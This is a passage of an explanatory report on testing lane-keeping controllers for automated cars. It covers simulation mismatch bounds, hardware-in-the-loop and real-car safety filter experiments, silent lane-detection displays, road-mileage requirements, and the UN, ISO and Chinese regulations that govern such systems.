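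Vincent and colleagues tested their bound entirely in simulation, using a four-legged robot that started each run in a slightly different random state. They computed bounds with one amount of randomness in the starting state, then changed that amount to stand in for the real world. For each change, they estimated the true failure rate from 10,000 runs and computed 1,000 new bounds to see how often they exceeded that rate. They did this with α at 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. Whenever the true increase in failures was no larger than α, the bound held at least as often as guaranteed.

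The theorem guarantees that result, so the experiment mainly confirms the arithmetic. It doesn't show how to choose α, which Vincent and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult. The experiment also changed only the starting states, whereas a wrong tyre model would change how the car moves throughout the drive.

### Estimating the mismatch from matched drives

A tester can estimate α by driving the same roads in simulation and with a real car. Suppose 40 matched pairs of episodes include three with a violation in both, four with one only on the real road and one with a violation only in simulation. The real rate is 17.5% and the simulated rate is 10%, so the best estimate of α is the difference, 7.5 points. Its standard error is about 5.5 points, so α could plausibly be as high as 16 or 17. Many more real drives would narrow this down, but a tester who had them could calculate the real violation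 rate directly. Matched drives are therefore most useful when α stays about the same in conditions the real car hasn't driven, which is an assumption.

Comparing clearances can provide more information from the same drives. Suppose the real car's smallest clearance in those drives is never more than 10 cm below the simulated one. If that limit holds generally, every real violation corresponds to a simulated episode with less than 10 cm of clearance, so the share of such episodes is an upper bound on q_real. For a controller whose smallest simulated clearance averages 0.40 m, with a standard deviation of 0.15 m, about 0.4% of simulated episodes include a violation and 2.3% have less than 10 cm of clearance, so α is at most 1.9 percentage points.

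Rankings of controllers may carry over to real roads better than individual failures do. The camera and lidar networks in *VISTA 2.0* ranked in the same order on a real car as in simulation. But many of the failures that Sorokin and colleagues found in one simulator did not recur reliably in others, so those simulators can't all match the real road.

### Adding real steering hardware

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real components to a simulated car and road, which removes some sources of mismatch but not others. In November 2026, *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers* reported such a test of a lane-keeping controller. The controller steers towards a point ahead on a preferred path and isn't a neural network. The researchers fitted the path and the distance to that point to each of two drivers' recorded driving.

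The simulator sent the car's position, heading and speed to an automotive computer over a CAN bus, the data network that production cars use. Every 10 milliseconds the computer commanded a steering-wheel angle, and a motor turned a physical steering wheel to that angle. The measured angle then went back to the simulator. The wheel lagged its commands by about 130 milliseconds.

Each driver's controller drove three left turns five times. The researchers compared its path with an offline prediction from the kinematic bicycle model, then repeated the comparison with an ideal simulated wheel. Each table cell gives driver 1's value, then driver 2's, in metres. The path differences are root-mean-square averages.

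| Left turn | Path difference, ideal wheel | Path difference, real wheel | Smallest clearance, offline | Smallest clearance, real wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 m radius, 39 km/h | 0.013, 0.008 | 0.013, 0.008 | 0.63, 0.63 | 0.65, 0.63 |
| 170 m radius, 55 km/h | 0.034, 0.017 | 0.038, 0.018 | 0.52, 0.60 | 0.56, 0.61 |
| 140 m radius, 65 km/h | 0.055, 0.026 | 0.064, 0.030 | 0.37, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.57 |

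The real wheel added at most 9 mm to the mismatch. Most of the mismatch arose between the bicycle model and the more detailed simulated car, and it grew with sideways acceleration. The three turns reached about 0.6, 1.4 and 2.3 m/s². These are well below the roughly 8 m/s² that tyres can supply on a dry road, so the test doesn't show how large the mismatch becomes near the limit of grip. The researchers also corrected the steering for the simulated car's tendency to run wide, using constants estimated from recordings of that car. A developer with less accurate constants would probably see a larger mismatch.

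The smallest clearance in the 30 runs was 0.45 m, above the 0.25 m warning threshold. The three turns were new, but the threshold wasn't an independent check because the fitting procedure penalised any clearance below 0.25 m.

The test is good evidence that the controller runs on real hardware, copes with the steering delay and follows its predicted path to within a few centimetres on gentle left turns. It provides almost no information about the violation rate. Thirty independent runs without a violation would put the rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, but repeating the same turn five times adds little information. Counting each combination of driver and turn once leaves six runs and a bound of 39%, which would be valid only if the turns had been drawn at random. The test also included no right turns and no camera, since the simulator gave the controller the exact position.

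### A real car in a virtual lane

In *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter* (2025), Vörös, Li and colleagues tested a safety filter, a safety layer of the kind described earlier, on a real car in a virtual lane. A human driver steered and deliberately tried to leave the lane, so the experiment tested the filter and not a learned controller.

The car drove on a closed test area at 6, 8 and 10 m/s. Once it reached the set speed, the computer placed a virtual lane 3.5 m wide around it. The driver couldn't see the lane and could sense its edges only from the filter's response. A precise satellite positioning system supplied the car's state 200 times a second. In the published runs, one at each speed, the filter kept the car inside the lane with a sideways acceleration below 2 m/s².

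The real car left the safe set slightly, which it had not done in simulation. Vörös and colleagues had designed the filter with the kinematic bicycle model, but the real car responded to each change in steering with a delay, which they attribute to the tyres and to flexibility in the steering system. The car still stayed in its lane because the safe set, an ellipse in lateral position and heading, lay inside the larger set of all states that keep the car's four corners within the lane.

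This margin varies with the car's heading. Based on the published dimensions, a car parallel to the lane is still 25 cm from the lane edge when it reaches the edge of the ellipse. When the car points about 12 degrees outwards, the ellipse allows a front corner to come within about 3 cm of the lane edge. The same modelling error could therefore be harmless in one state and cause a violation in another. Vörös and colleagues say that higher speeds would require a model with tyre forces and flexible steering.

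The filter accepts steering from any source, so the result is also encouraging for learned controllers with a similar layer. But the result depended on the computer setting the lane's position. If a camera misplaced the lane by 25 cm, the error could use up the whole safety margin.

### When the car doesn't warn its driver

Production cars have to find the lane with a camera, and many show the driver whether they have found it. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined how complete this display is. They compared each car's display with the lane confidence of a separate windscreen camera system over 39,800 seconds of real driving in 13 models from three manufacturers. They call a second silent if the display reads "detected" while the separate camera's confidence is below 0.5.

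There were 216 silent seconds per hour of driving. In most of them the driver was steering, often through a sharp turn, but Yang and colleagues inferred from low steering torque over the next three seconds that the driver was not in control for 48 seconds per hour. In half of the low-confidence periods that lasted two seconds or more, the display never reported a lost lane. Toyota and Lexus cars had 271 silent seconds per hour, Hyundai 209 and Honda 37, but the cars drove on different roads, so these figures are not a fair comparison of the makes.

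The cars also moved sideways more after silent seconds without the driver in control. Within three seconds, they moved more than 50 cm sideways in 46% of cases, compared with 6% when the display and the separate camera agreed that the lane was visible. After adjustment for speed, road shape and vehicle model, lateral position typically varied about 60% more.

The separate camera's low confidence doesn't prove that the car's own camera had lost the lane. The hourly rates are probably higher than in ordinary driving because the recordings come from a collection of difficult driving. The separate camera also measured the sideways movement, and its readings are less reliable when its confidence is low. But the difference was about as large on clear markings and in daylight, which suggests that measurement noise isn't the whole explanation.

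The display warns the driver, whereas an evaluator defines a simulated test's warning state from the car's true position, without using the car's software. A car 0.2 m from the lane edge is in the invented test's warning state even if its display reads "detected", and a centred car whose camera loses the markings may warn its driver while outside that state. Spending little time in the warning state therefore doesn't show that a driver would be warned in time. Testing that requires a simulator that runs the car's warning software on realistic images, logs each warning and models how quickly drivers respond.

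### How much road driving would be enough

Testing on real roads removes the mismatch, but rare events then require enormous distances. Kalra and Paddock made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 fatal injuries per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to cover

−ln(0.05) / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

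without a single death. This is the earlier zero-violation bound with miles in place of episodes. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting the cars into service.

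Ten years later, Waymo has covered a comparable distance. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. This mileage is much more informative about injury crashes than about deaths, because injury crashes are far more common. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used for human drivers, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, driving that distance would result in about 200 reported injuries.

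Waymo accumulated this mileage in service, so it doesn't resolve Kalra and Paddock's question of how to judge safety before the first release. The mileage also reflects Waymo's complete driving system in the places where it operates, so it can't be used as evidence that a new lane-keeping network is safe.

Lane departures are more practical to test for on real roads than deaths. Testing the earlier limit of 0.1% per one-minute episode requires 2,995 episodes without a departure, or about 3,600 km of driving at 20 m/s. A road test of this size is feasible and would check the simulator's prediction directly.

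### What regulators ask for

Regulators combine simulation with physical tests and reviews of the manufacturer's safety work. Which rules apply depends on whether the driver remains responsible. *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from UNECE, the UN body that oversees international vehicle rules, covers automated lane-keeping systems that steer and control speed without further driver commands. The original text allowed them only in passenger cars, at up to 60 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

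Under Regulation 157, the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Where no more specific rule applies, it must reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. The manufacturer demonstrates this to a technical service through physical tests and an inspection of its safety approach. The inspection is particularly important for conditions the tests don't cover.

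Under the regulation, the car must not cross a lane marking during an evasive manoeuvre, measured from the outer edge of the front tyre to the outer edge of the marking. Euro NCAP's definition is stricter because it uses the inner side of the marking. The regulation also requires the system to warn immediately if it can't confirm that the driver is available, and to ask the driver to take over if the warning continues for 15 seconds.

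A different regulation, UN Regulation 171, covers driver assistance that leaves the driver responsible. It includes annexes on physical tests and on judging the credibility of simulation tools.

A broader UN regulation on automated driving, number 185, is not yet in force. United Nations (2026) notified its member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a companion global regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing, a documented safety case, and monitoring after the cars go into service.

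ISO/PAS 34506 (ISO, 2026), published on 7 October 2026 as a Publicly Available Specification, addresses which simulators regulators should trust. It sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment for both open-loop and closed-loop use. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes three levels of qualification, which cover how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it.

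The ISO document does not cover validating individual models, such as those for sensors or vehicle motion, or evaluating the driving system itself. A qualified simulator may justify a smaller α, but a developer still has to check the tyre and camera models separately and show how often the controller leaves its lane.

China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 systems, which can ask a driver to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't rely on a driver within their operating conditions. According to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026), manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests, and Level 3 cars must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

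SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a summary by a European standardisation project in China, adds that the systems must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. Compliance has three parts: a review of the company's safety capability, an audit of its safety file, and third-party tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road. Independent testers who repeat tests in all three settings are more likely to notice if the simulated results are too favourable. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that a separate mandatory standard covers single-lane driver assistance from 1 January 2027.
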